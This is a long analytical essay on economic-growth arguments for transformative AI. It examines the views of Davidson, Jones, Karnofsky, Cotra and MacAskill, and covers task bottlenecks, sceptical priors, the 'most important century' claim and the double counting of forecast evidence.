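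Economists who forecast growth don't expect it to become explosive. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. But the experts were given growth data only for the twentieth century and the survey didn't mention AI, so their answers don't show how they would judge Davidson's argument.

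### Tasks that AI can't do

Jones's main objection is that growth ends up depending on whatever an economy does badly. He writes that in 2018 one Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Such gains made food so cheap that farming shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent, and further improvements in farming now add little to total output. Similarly, the number of computer calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 per cent a year, yet overall productivity growth seems to have slowed. People spend a growing share of their income on things that improve slowly, such as medical care, travel and repairs.

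Davidson agrees that this explains why earlier automation did not speed up growth. He argues that full automation would be different because no slow tasks would be left. Jones doubts that AI will be able to do everything, and adds that replacing the workers isn't always enough. Self-driving cars would remove the need for drivers, but building more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. That would take a new kind of vehicle, and inventing one might require experiments that AI can't speed up. For example, if testing a theory required a larger particle collider, someone would have to build it first.

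The two men also disagreed about how much partial automation could achieve. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 per cent, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, a shortage in one task holds back the whole economy, and lower values make the bottleneck worse. Davidson used an elasticity of two-thirds. Jones doesn't give his value, but in Davidson's calculation an elasticity of about 0.37 would produce a gain of 50 per cent.

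Davidson's calculation leaves out the people who used to do the automated tasks and could now help with the remaining ones. Erdil and Besiroglu include them. In their formula, output rises by a factor of f^(−1/(1−σ)), where f is the share of tasks that AI can't do and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

| Tasks AI can't do | σ = 2/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
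| 25% | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 32 times |

Even with no substitution, automating half the tasks would double output, because twice as many people could do each of the remaining tasks. Jones's 50 per cent is therefore too low unless many displaced workers cannot change jobs. But the formula assumes that AI does its tasks in unlimited quantities, which would take far more computing power than exists. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the hardware available when they wrote could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

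Whether these gains count as explosive growth depends on how quickly they arrive. An eightfold rise in output is enough for about eight years of growth at 30 per cent, but spread over 30 years it adds only about 7 per cent a year. Most of the gain also comes late. With an elasticity of one-half, automating the first half of all tasks quadruples output, and automating another 40 per cent multiplies it by a further 25. Steady progress in automation could therefore have modest effects for a long time and then very large ones. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest the whole process could take, though they can't rule out longer delays.

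The condition for accelerating growth assumes that AI replaces labour completely. If some essential tasks always need people, growth can't keep accelerating, and AI can bring at most a temporary surge. Such tasks could remain if people want human carers or priests, or if AI systems stay too unreliable to work without supervision. Jones came fairly close to this view. He considered decades of growth at 30 per cent extremely implausible, since 25 years of it would make people several hundred times richer, but he found a single decade more plausible. A decade would still meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

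### Scarce inputs and resistance

Land and energy can't grow with output indefinitely. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is built up, and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Without improvements in efficiency, the economy would run out of land to build on after growing about 67-fold. At 30 per cent a year, that would take 16 years, so these limits leave room for a short period of explosive growth.

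It is harder to say whether companies could build factories, power stations and mines quickly enough. China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached about 15 per cent, but it was copying technology from other countries. Jones points out that growth of 30 per cent a year would make much equipment obsolete within a few years. Davidson suggests that AI could raise output greatly without new infrastructure, by giving everyone expert medical advice, teaching and legal help, or guiding less skilled workers. But people want only so much advice, so spending on it would level off and other tasks would again hold back growth.

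Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the chance of an unforeseen obstacle. They note that growth has risen about 30-fold since the farming era and that one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing with output. From this they calculate a 40 per cent chance that another will appear before growth rises tenfold again. They then lower the estimate after considering land, energy and capital individually. The figure rests on one past case, so it is little more than a guess, but it is useful because it takes into account that the historical acceleration ended.

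People may also resist automation. Jones expects doctors, lawyers, pilots and public-sector unions to oppose technology that makes their skills worthless. He notes that most people live in countries that don't make full use of existing technology, often because of bad government, and he sees no argument that AI would solve this. Davidson replies that only one region has to allow full automation. Its economy would then grow until other regions copied it or it made up most of world output.

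Erdil and Besiroglu likewise think that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They cite Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. Smugglers evaded the bans from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government repealed them. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals. But the countries that received the machines wanted them, so the example is weaker evidence of what happens when voters or professions oppose a technology in their own country.

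### The absence of explosive sectors

If explosive growth were close, some part of the economy should already show it. British manufacturing, for example, grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected total output. William Nordhaus (2021) looked for similar signs in American data on productivity, wages, capital and information technology. Five of his seven tests suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it was, but too slowly to get there before around 2100.

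Davidson takes this as evidence against explosive growth before about 2040, but not later in the century. Nordhaus's data ended around 2014, before AI had much economic effect, and nobody knows how much warning such statistics would give. Rapid growth in one sector would also be a weak sign on its own. A market can grow by 40 per cent a year simply because it is small, and in computing, falling prices cancelled much of the growth in quantity. A better sign would be a sector that grew quickly while its share of total output rose, because it would then contribute more and more to the growth of the whole economy.

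### What the historical curve adds

Under the causal model, the growth record is evidence that the ideas loop is real. If the loop drove growth, growth should have accelerated while rising output led to more people and stopped accelerating when it no longer did. The record fits this sequence reasonably well, though growth before 1500 may not have accelerated steadily and the acceleration may have ended for several reasons. Without this evidence, the models would rest mostly on data from the past century, when the full loop was not operating.

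However, the curve can't provide a date. Roodman's median of 2047 assumes that the same process has operated since antiquity and will continue. In Davidson's account, the loop broke around 1880 and will restart only if AI can replace most workers, and past output figures can't show when that will happen. Davidson took his dates from other evidence. In one survey, AI researchers put the chance of full automation by 2080 at about 30 or 60 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Cotra's work implied about a 70 per cent chance of human-level AI by then, and Davidson's own comparison with earlier technological projects gave about 15 per cent.

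He also built a version of the historical model that starts from recent growth of about 3.5 per cent a year instead of the roughly 7 per cent that models like Roodman's imply. This delays explosive growth by about 40 years, which would move Roodman's median date for the first year of growth above 30 per cent from 2043 to the 2080s. The adjusted model corrects the starting point but still leaves out the break in the loop.

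The curve also doesn't show how quickly growth would accelerate if the loop restarted. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, with AI replacing all labour and research as difficult as Bloom's data suggest, the scale exponent approaches 1/(1 + 3.1), or about 0.24, compared with Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55. Each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 18 per cent instead of 46 per cent. But companies can build computers much faster than parents can raise children, so growth might jump as soon as AI could replace workers and then accelerate more gradually. The size of the jump would depend on the cost of AI systems and the number of tasks they could do, neither of which we can estimate from the history of world output.

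## How far the growth record answers a sceptical prior

Karnofsky uses figures for past output to judge how much evidence a forecast of transformative AI needs. The figures aren't enough to predict when growth will next speed up or by how much. How much evidence the forecast needs depends on the prior, the probability someone gives it before looking at the details of AI research. A person with a sceptical prior starts from a very low probability because transformative AI would break with ordinary experience.

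### The sceptic's argument

Karnofsky sets out the sceptic's case himself. It has three premises:

1. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for generations.
2. Transformative AI would break that pattern, because growth would rise to 20 or 30 per cent a year, and possibly to 100 per cent or more.
3. A forecast that breaks with a long and steady pattern needs very strong evidence.

Conclusion: a forecast of transformative AI this century needs very strong evidence.

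The third premise is a sensible rule in everyday life. Colleges have mattered for hundreds of years, so anyone who expects them to be obsolete in ten years should explain why the next decade will be different. Sceptics can also point out that growth in the richest countries isn't speeding up, and argue that if AI were about to transform everything, it should at least be raising American growth by now.

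Karnofsky finds this reasonable, and it makes him especially doubtful about transformative AI by 2036, though he still gives that more than a 10 per cent chance. He mainly disagrees with the first premise, because he thinks the steady pattern is too short and unusual to serve as the standard.

### A short period of fast growth

The economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two of the roughly hundred centuries since farming began. For most of that time it grew at less than a tenth of its present rate. A person who takes recent growth as normal is generalising from about 2 per cent of the period.

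Karnofsky adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in the rest of history combined. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any economy that has more than doubled in two centuries has added more in that time than in all its earlier history, even if its growth rate has never changed. The modern period is unusual because the growth rate has risen.

Science and technology seem to show the same pattern. Karnofsky counted the pages of Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries, which begins in 4 million BCE, and found that 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. He grants that reference books may favour recent events.

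The sceptic can accept all this and still defend the first premise. The past two centuries may be unusual, but they are the only ones with modern science, industry and falling birth rates, and the rest of this century will probably resemble them more than it resembles the Middle Ages. On this view, growth in 1400 is weak evidence about growth in 2080.

How much reassurance a steady record provides depends on its length. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate this for someone who knows nothing else. If a pattern has held in each of the past N years, the rule gives the chance that it will fail at least once in the next n years:

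chance of a break = n/(N + n + 1)

With 120 years of steady growth at the frontier and 79 years left in the century when Karnofsky wrote, the chance of a break before the century ends is 79/200, or about 40 per cent. This figure ignores other things people know about growth, so it isn't a literal estimate, but it illustrates why 120 steady years are not strong evidence about the next 79. The break could also be a slowdown, which wouldn't support the case for transformative AI.

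### Why growth of 2 per cent must end

Karnofsky's claim that the present pattern can't last rests on his comparison with the number of atoms in the galaxy. He extends growth of 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years:

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

He then estimates how many atoms the galaxy contains. A high estimate of its mass is 4.5 × 10¹² times that of the sun, and the sun weighs about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. Dividing the total by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, gives:

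(4.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10³⁰)/(1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms

Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. People could not reach more atoms outside the galaxy, because even light needs far longer than 8,200 years to leave it.

Some readers objected that output measures value, so creative people could keep making life better without using more material. Karnofsky (2021), in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, answers that this still can't sustain 2 per cent growth for so long. The calculation is also robust to large errors in the limit, because compound growth overtakes them. If each atom could support a trillion times as much value as the calculation allows, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would use up the extra room in about 1,400 years.

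Energy limits would probably apply sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

These calculations show that growth has to eventually slow or stop, but they don't show that it will speed up first. Growth could decline gently from now on, or continue at 2 per cent for several thousand years and then decline.

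Physical limits on growth do not indicate that a change will come this century. Output can double about 232 times before it exceeds the number of atoms in our galaxy, and 79 years of 2 per cent growth would use up just over two of those doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that the present pattern must end in one of the next 82 centuries, each equally likely. The chance that it ends in this one is about 1.2 per cent, which most sceptics would accept.

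The calculation is therefore a good answer to someone who thinks modern growth is permanent. But a sceptic about transformative AI only needs to believe that this growth will last until 2100. Karnofsky claims this century is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be. That makes it unusual, but doesn't distinguish it from the next century.

Explosive growth would run into the same limits much earlier. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20. Any growth explosion would therefore be brief, and people living shortly before it might see nothing unusual in their growth statistics.

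### The ignorance story and the expert survey

Davidson argues that past rises in growth are too poorly understood for anyone to rule out another, a view he calls the "ignorance story". He recommends it to people who distrust all the models of growth. To rule out explosive growth, they would have to reject every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do while claiming not to know how growth works.

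According to the ignorance story, we understand growth too poorly to rule out explosive growth, but someone could accept this and still give it a probability of only 1 per cent. The same ignorance also makes it harder to rule out stagnation or collapse. The ignorance story is therefore a good reason not to be extremely confident that growth will stay near 3 per cent, but it is little help in choosing between, say, a 5 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of explosive growth.

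Davidson argues that growth of 30 per cent should not be rejected as unprecedented, because the growth rate has already risen tenfold twice. These are precedents for the size of the rise but not for its speed. The faster of the two took about 500 years, whereas reaching 30 per cent by 2100 would require another tenfold rise within 200 years of the last one. Someone who thinks the gaps between tenfold rises shrink regularly would expect this, but that view is the contested claim that growth accelerates with the size of the economy.

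Davidson contrasts his argument with the survey in which every growth expert thought average growth above 5 per cent unlikely. On average, they forecast that world income per person would grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Individual answers fitted a normal distribution (the bell curve) well, and one with that mean and standard deviation gives only about a 0.4 per cent chance of average growth above 5 per cent.

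Davidson has other reservations about the survey, besides the fact that it did not mention AI or growth before 1900. The participants began with a warm-up question about recent American growth, which may have influenced their answers. Long-run forecasting is not a major specialism, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Nobody asked them about outcomes they considered less than 10 per cent likely, so each of them could have given explosive growth a 9 per cent chance, though Davidson doubts that they did.

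The survey also asked about average growth, which can stay low even if growth explodes near the end of the century. Suppose income per person grows by 2 per cent a year for 75 years and then by 30 per cent a year for five. The average over the 80 years is about 3.6 per cent, well within the experts' range. Ten years at 30 per cent would be needed to bring the average to about 5 per cent. The experts probably weren't imagining anything like this, but their answers contradict Davidson's forecast less than they first appear to.

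More seriously, the survey adds little to the sceptic's first premise. Davidson found that economists' projections to 2100 mostly use data from after 1900 and assume that technology will keep improving at a constant rate. Such models are suitable if this century resembles the last, but they can't estimate the chance that it won't. If the experts relied on the same data and assumptions, their agreement mainly restates the record of steady growth. It is still some evidence, because people who study growth presumably know of reasons for its steadiness that they had no chance to explain. Davidson suggests further research into why experts dismiss explosive growth.

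### Counting past transitions

A sceptic may prefer to set a prior by counting how often growth has changed fundamentally in the past. The result depends enormously on the unit of counting. The following example is an illustration and not anyone's forecast. It assumes that transitions happen at random, at a constant average rate per unit. If k transitions have happened in N units, and the next century contains n units, the chance of at least one more is:

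chance = 1 − e^(−k·n/N)

There has been one past transition if only the arrival of industry counts, and two if farming counts as well. The 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE contain 120 centuries. In Roodman's series, output doubled about 15.5 times in that period, and growing at 3 per cent a year it would double another 4.3 times in the next century.

People are a third possible unit. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) cites an estimate that at least 100 billion people have lived so far. If world population stays near 8 billion and people live for about 80 years, roughly 10 billion more will be born in a century.

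| Unit | Number so far | Number in the next century | Chance, one past transition | Chance, two past transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 100 billion | 10 billion | 10% | 18% |
| Doublings of output | 15.5 | 4.3 | 24% | 43% |

The same history gives a prior anywhere from about 1 per cent to more than 40 per cent, depending on whether one counts centuries, people or doublings. The lower the prior, the stronger the evidence needed to overcome it. One measure of that strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Karnofsky thinks transformative AI by 2100 is about two in three likely. To reach that probability, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 120 to 240 if he starts from the count of centuries, 9 to 19 from the count of people, and 3 to 6 from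 the count of doublings. These figures understate the evidence he needs, because they treat any new transition as if it were transformative AI.

Counting centuries makes sense if transitions have causes unrelated to population or output, such as a change in climate. But it gives a year with four million people alive as much weight as a year with eight billion. It is also very sensitive to the starting date. If the count starts when anatomically modern humans appeared, about 300,000 years ago, two transitions in 3,000 centuries give a chance of only 0.07 per cent. The count of doublings hardly changes, because the economy grew so slowly before farming. At Hanson's estimate of 224,000 years per doubling, the extra time adds 1.3 doublings and lowers the chance from 43 to 40 per cent.

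The stability of the doubling count is an advantage, but using the count assumes much of what is in dispute. It treats each doubling as equally likely to bring a transition, whether the doubling takes 3,000 years or 20. This would be reasonable if every breakthrough required proportionally more effort than the last, so that only a much larger economy could produce the next one, but not if transitions depended mostly on particular circumstances, such as England's cheap coal, which was in the ground whatever the size of the economy.

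Counting people seems easier to defend, because people make the inventions that change how economies grow. It needs only a weak form of Kremer's assumption, that more people are more likely to produce a breakthrough, and it doesn't require growth to accelerate smoothly. It may still overstate the chance if ideas are getting harder to find, since each new person would then contribute less than earlier ones did. But a much larger share of people work in research now than in the past, which would make it understate the chance.

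Even with the right unit, one or two events provide very little evidence. If two transitions have happened among 100 billion people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of another in the next century runs from about 2 to 51 per cent. A transition could also begin this century without bringing growth close to 30 per cent by 2100, since farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries.

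Davidson had met a similar problem in an earlier report, which Karnofsky also uses. In it, he tried to estimate when AI might match human abilities, based almost solely on how long people have been trying to build it and with how much effort. Laplace's rule gives about a 54 per cent chance of success between 2021 and 2100 if the attempt began in 1956, but 0.8 per cent if people have in some sense been trying since civilisation began 10,000 years ago.

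Davidson extended rules of this kind and also counted effort in researchers' time and computing power. The starting date then matters much less because, whichever date one chooses, a large part of all the research and computation devoted to the problem will fall in the coming decades. His central estimates were 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100, and his range for 2100 was 5 to 35 per cent. To get from 20 per cent to two in three, Karnofsky needs a likelihood ratio of about 8, which is demanding but which ordinary evidence can provide.

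### Removing an objection and adding evidence

Sceptics offer steady economic growth as evidence against transformative AI. Karnofsky points out that growth has not always been steady over the longer record. This removes one reason for a very low prior on transformative AI, but it doesn't give a reason to believe that capable AI is coming.

To count as positive evidence, the growth record would have to be more probable if transformative AI arrives this century than if it doesn't, and it is hard to see why it would be. Estimates of output in antiquity or in 1820 would be the same whether AI researchers succeed in 2060 or fail, so the likelihood ratio for those estimates is close to 1. Recent figures are slightly more relevant, but they favour the sceptic because growth in the most advanced economies has not risen.

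The growth record tells us more about what AI would do if it arrived than about whether it will arrive. Davidson estimates the probability of explosive growth by multiplying the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by the chance that it then causes explosive growth. If the ideas feedback loop drove past acceleration, the second probability should be higher, because AI workers could restore the loop. But the first depends on how hard it is to build such systems, which output figures can't show.

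Davidson says that in one sense he is claiming "this time is different", since he expects research on AI to bring far larger economic returns than the average research of the past century. In another sense he is claiming that this time will be the same, because a workforce that grows with output would have the effect it had before 1880. The growth record supports his claim about the past, but expecting the unusual returns also requires believing that AI can replace workers in nearly every task.

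Removing the objection can still change what people should believe. Someone who dismissed Cotra's forecast only because it conflicted with steady growth should now consider her evidence on its merits, but this gives no reason for a change of mind to someone who doubts that researchers can build such AI at all.

### MacAskill on the most influential time

The sceptic's argument from steady growth concerns the arrival of transformative AI. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected to the broader idea that the present is the most important time in history. He noted that many of his fellow longtermists, who believe that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most, gave this idea more than a 30 per cent chance, which he thought was far too high.

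In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing them for later. He tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

He argues that, before looking at the evidence, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all humans, past and future. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the chance is far lower.

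Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to 10 per cent requires a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill compares this with the ratio of about 3 from a well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance. Statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. The arguments that this century is pivotal are informal, and he doesn't see how they could be millions of times stronger than such a trial.

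MacAskill thinks the belief that one lives at the most important time is suspicious, because faulty reasoning could so easily produce it. He sees it as suspicious in the same way as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order. Every shuffle produces an extremely improbable order, but a perfect one suggests that nobody shuffled the pack. Present events are more vivid than past or future ones, which can make them seem more important. Li Si, an adviser in ancient China, urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

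Karnofsky says an argument like this was his own biggest source of hesitation. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, he gets a prior between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 for any one century. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million. He answers that a civilisation with billions of years ahead is now at its very beginning, where a turning point is more likely than in a random century. He finds it reasonable to give a 10 per cent chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which is 1 in 1,000 per century if spread evenly.

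Karnofsky has reduced the burden of proof by several orders of magnitude, but he acknowledges a remaining gap between 1 in 1,000 and his own estimate of 15 to 30 per cent that this is the most important century. Closing that gap takes a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, which is more than the level MacAskill describes as decisive.

MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument against his sceptical prior. He makes a version of the atoms calculation, assuming 2 per cent growth for 10,000 years, and accepts that growth as fast as today's can occupy only a small part of a long future. He adds that if the fate of the future depends on a few critical inventions, people are more likely to come across one of them while technology is advancing quickly. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a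 10 per cent chance that it falls within these 10,000 years.

But 10,000 years contain 100 centuries, and MacAskill objects that the argument doesn't favour this one over others in the next few millennia. Dividing 10 per cent evenly among the 100 centuries gives 1 in 1,000 again. His criticism is strong because it accepts the growth record and shows that it gives little reason to single out the present century.

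His base rate is less secure. Mogensen points out that MacAskill builds survival into the hypothesis by assuming that astronomically many people will follow us. Many of those who think the present is pivotal believe the opposite, that humanity might soon die out. If the size of the future population is uncertain, the prior should be the average of 1/N over the possible sizes, and not 1 divided by the average size. In symbols:

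prior = E(1/N), not 1/E(N)

Here N is the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions, and E means the average weighted by probability. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the prior is at least 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, however many people might live if humanity survives. By comparison, MacAskill's method gives one in a million trillion for a future of a trillion trillion people.

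Mogensen's correction leaves the prior low, but it shows that the most extreme figures come from how MacAskill words the claim. MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge and so should keep growing. Mogensen notices that this implies people today are more influential than everyone before them, which by MacAskill's own reasoning should have seemed very unlikely in advance. If evidence can overcome the base rate when comparing people today with past people, it could in principle do so when comparing them with future people.

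Karnofsky objects more generally to arguments from a sceptical prior. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule of always concluding that they don't is dangerous if they need to act. This is a fair warning against treating a prior as a final answer. But people in every other century would reach the right conclusion by following the same rule, so the objection is no reason to think that this century is the exception.

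### Whether "most important" can be tested

Other critics object that Karnofsky's claim can't be tested. He doesn't define importance as a quantity or explain how to compare centuries, and his estimate of 15 to 30 per cent applies to "one sense or another" of "most important century". A reader can broadly agree with him without knowing what would make the claim false. MacAskill could attack a precise claim about influence only because he wrote the definition himself, and his definition concerns when philanthropists should spend, which is not Karnofsky's main subject.

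The critics' most relevant point about economic history is that Karnofsky often goes from observing that this century is unusual to suggesting that unusual events are likely in it. Fast growth makes transformative AI more likely only if the two are connected. MacAskill's point about critical inventions provides one such connection, and the ideas feedback loop provides another. Without a connection, great uncertainty about the future does not support the forecast, because it also makes a much later date for transformative AI more plausible.

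The claim that this could be the most important century is vaguer than the forecasts that support it. Most people would recognise either of the two events behind Karnofsky's estimate, the end of human primacy and a stable galaxy-wide civilisation, though they might argue about borderline cases. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense is easier still to check, because statisticians in 2100 could look for growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year. Such growth would settle the dispute about steady growth in Karnofsky's favour, but a later century might still bring a larger change and prove more important.

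## Whether the growth evidence is independent of other AI forecasts

Karnofsky considered the growth record alongside a forecast based on the cost of computing, a survey of AI researchers and a calculation from the history of research efforts. Four lines of evidence seem more convincing than one, but only if each adds information that the others lack. If a forecast of AI already uses the growth record, adding that record separately counts it twice.

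### How double counting inflates a probability

Odds make the effect easy to calculate. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

final odds = prior odds × ratio for A × ratio for B, given A

The last ratio is "given A", so it should measure only what B adds for someone who already knows A. Double counting means using B's full ratio when A already accounts for part of it.

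To take invented numbers, suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. The growth record doubles those odds, and a forecast based on computing costs multiplies them by 4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 1/4 × 2 × 4 = 2, a probability of 67 per cent. But if the computing forecast already contains the growth evidence, its factor of 4 includes the factor of 2, so the odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 50 per cent. If the overlap is only partial, and the growth record still multiplies the odds by 1.5, the probability is 60 per cent.

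The error from treating overlapping sources as independent grows with the number of sources. Five reports that each double the odds would raise a probability of 20 per cent to 89 per cent if they were independent, but only to 33 per cent if they all restated the same fact.

Sceptics can also count the same evidence twice. Someone who starts at a probability of 50 per cent might halve the odds because growth has been steady for a century, and halve them again because AI has not yet raised American growth. That gives 20 per cent, but both reasons come largely from the same growth record, and counting it once gives 33 per cent.

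### The forecasts Karnofsky used

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), lists the sources for his probabilities in a two-part table. The part with probability estimates contains only the survey of AI researchers and Cotra's forecast. He puts the growth record under "burden of proof", along with the priors from research history, the argument that few centuries can be the most important, and a study of past hype about AI.

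Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. Nobody has trained such a system, so she uses the human brain as a guide. Her six comparisons give very different answers, and she weights each one. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarises them as follows.

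| Basis of the estimate | Weight | Typical number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | 15% | 10³² |
| Network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
| Brain-like network, medium tasks | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

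The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every estimate is far too low. The length of a task here means how much experience a system needs before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. A person would take between a second and about 17 minutes to process the same data for a short task, up to 12 days for a medium one, and up to 32 years for a long one. Cotra calls this length her biggest source of uncertainty.

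She then projects cheaper computing, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets. This gives a median date of 2052, which she rounds to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that she considered medians from 2040 to 2090 plausible. In a 2022 update she moved her own median to about 2040.

The 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers about human-level machine intelligence. Davidson's priors concern AI that matches human abilities. The table gives the four sets of probabilities.

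| Source | By 2036 | By mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Cotra | 18% | about 50% by 2050 | about 80% |
| Davidson's priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about 67% |

Karnofsky notes that a minority of the survey's respondents answered a slightly different question and gave much later dates. The critique found his forecast consistent with these sources, but recommended that he state the weight he gives each. Without the weights, readers can't calculate how much the growth record contributed to his final figures.

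### Overlaps in definitions and assumptions

Critics have published parts of the double-counting objection, but none of those cited here examines the possible overlaps one by one. The assessments below are original analysis, and the calculations only illustrate how much an overlap could matter.

Cotra defines transformative AI by the growth it causes, which is the most visible overlap between her forecast and the growth evidence. She said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that she wanted to identify AI progress that could be extremely good or extremely bad without arguing about whether it would come from one program or many, or whether a machine could love. Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same comparisons with the brain even if her definition had been somewhat different.

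A shared definition doesn't make evidence dependent, just as two medical tests for the same disease can be independent. But this definition obscures the step from capable AI to explosive growth. Cotra estimates when developers could afford a sufficiently capable system, and Davidson puts the chance that such a system would cause explosive growth at more than a third. If it were exactly a third, an 80 per cent chance of capable AI would mean only a 27 per cent chance of explosive growth. A reader who takes Cotra's 80 per cent as the probability of explosive growth has therefore already assumed that capable AI would almost certainly cause it. Growth theory is the main reason to believe that, so the reader can't use it again to raise the figure.

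The forecasts also share the assumption that AI can replace human labour. In Cotra's model, a large enough system with enough training can do the hardest work people do. Davidson's growth models produce an explosion if AI can do nearly every task. Karnofsky reports a common objection that trial-and-error training may never produce human reasoning, however large the system. He wouldn't bet on this but thinks it may be correct. If it is, both arguments fail, because Cotra's dates are too early and AI still can't do enough tasks to cause the explosion in Davidson's models.

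Because of this overlap, the growth evidence itself is not independent of other AI forecasts, and it wouldn't be even if the authors had never met. But the overlap is in the theory of what AI would do to growth, not in the historical output figures, which involve no assumption about AI. Davidson's models also assume that AI can replace workers, so their results are not evidence that researchers will build AI that can.

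### Economic growth inside the computing forecast

Cotra's forecast depends directly on economic growth in one place. She assumes a developer will spend at most 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP on training one system. Once spending reaches this limit, it can grow only as fast as that country's economy.

Economic growth has a small effect on the forecast date. At 3 per cent a year, an economy grows about 2.4-fold in 30 years. In Cotra's model, the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, and algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years. While both trends last, the same budget buys twice as much effective training about every 15 months. At that rate, 30 years of economic growth bring the date forward by about 19 months. By comparison, the typical training requirements for short and long tasks differ by a factor of 100,000, a gap that would take about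 21 years to close at the same rate.

Sceptics also expect growth of roughly 3 per cent. Cotra does not need the long acceleration since antiquity to justify her spending limit, so using this input in both arguments does not count Karnofsky's growth evidence twice.

The overlap is larger when forecasters adjust Cotra's result. Karnofsky suggests that her dates may be too late because AI that falls short of transformative could still earn a lot of money and help researchers make computing cheaper. Both effects would allow larger training runs. This is a small version of the ideas feedback loop in growth models. A forecaster who moves Cotra's date earlier for this reason, and then moves it earlier again because of the loop in growth models, counts the same mechanism twice.

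Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts also overlap because both use computing power. Davidson uses the computing power available to researchers as one of his measures of research effort in his priors, and Cotra extrapolates trends in the same quantity. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's 20 per cent probability and then updates on Cotra's report counts some of the expected growth in computing twice.

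Davidson's overall probability of explosive growth, about 30 per cent, depends even more directly on the other forecasts, because he took his dates for advanced AI from Cotra's work, the survey and his own priors. The figure is useful for estimating what will happen to the economy, but it can't count as a fourth piece of evidence about when AI will arrive.

### Colleagues and reviewers

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* counts six of the nine main sources in Karnofsky's table as Open Philanthropy analyses. Their authors also worked closely together. Davidson thanks Cotra for extensive guidance and says Roodman and the researcher Carl Shulman reviewed his drafts in depth. Cotra says her report grew out of discussions with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, though she describes the conclusions as her own. In *The "most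 important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky traces much of his thinking to Shulman, Amodei and Christiano.

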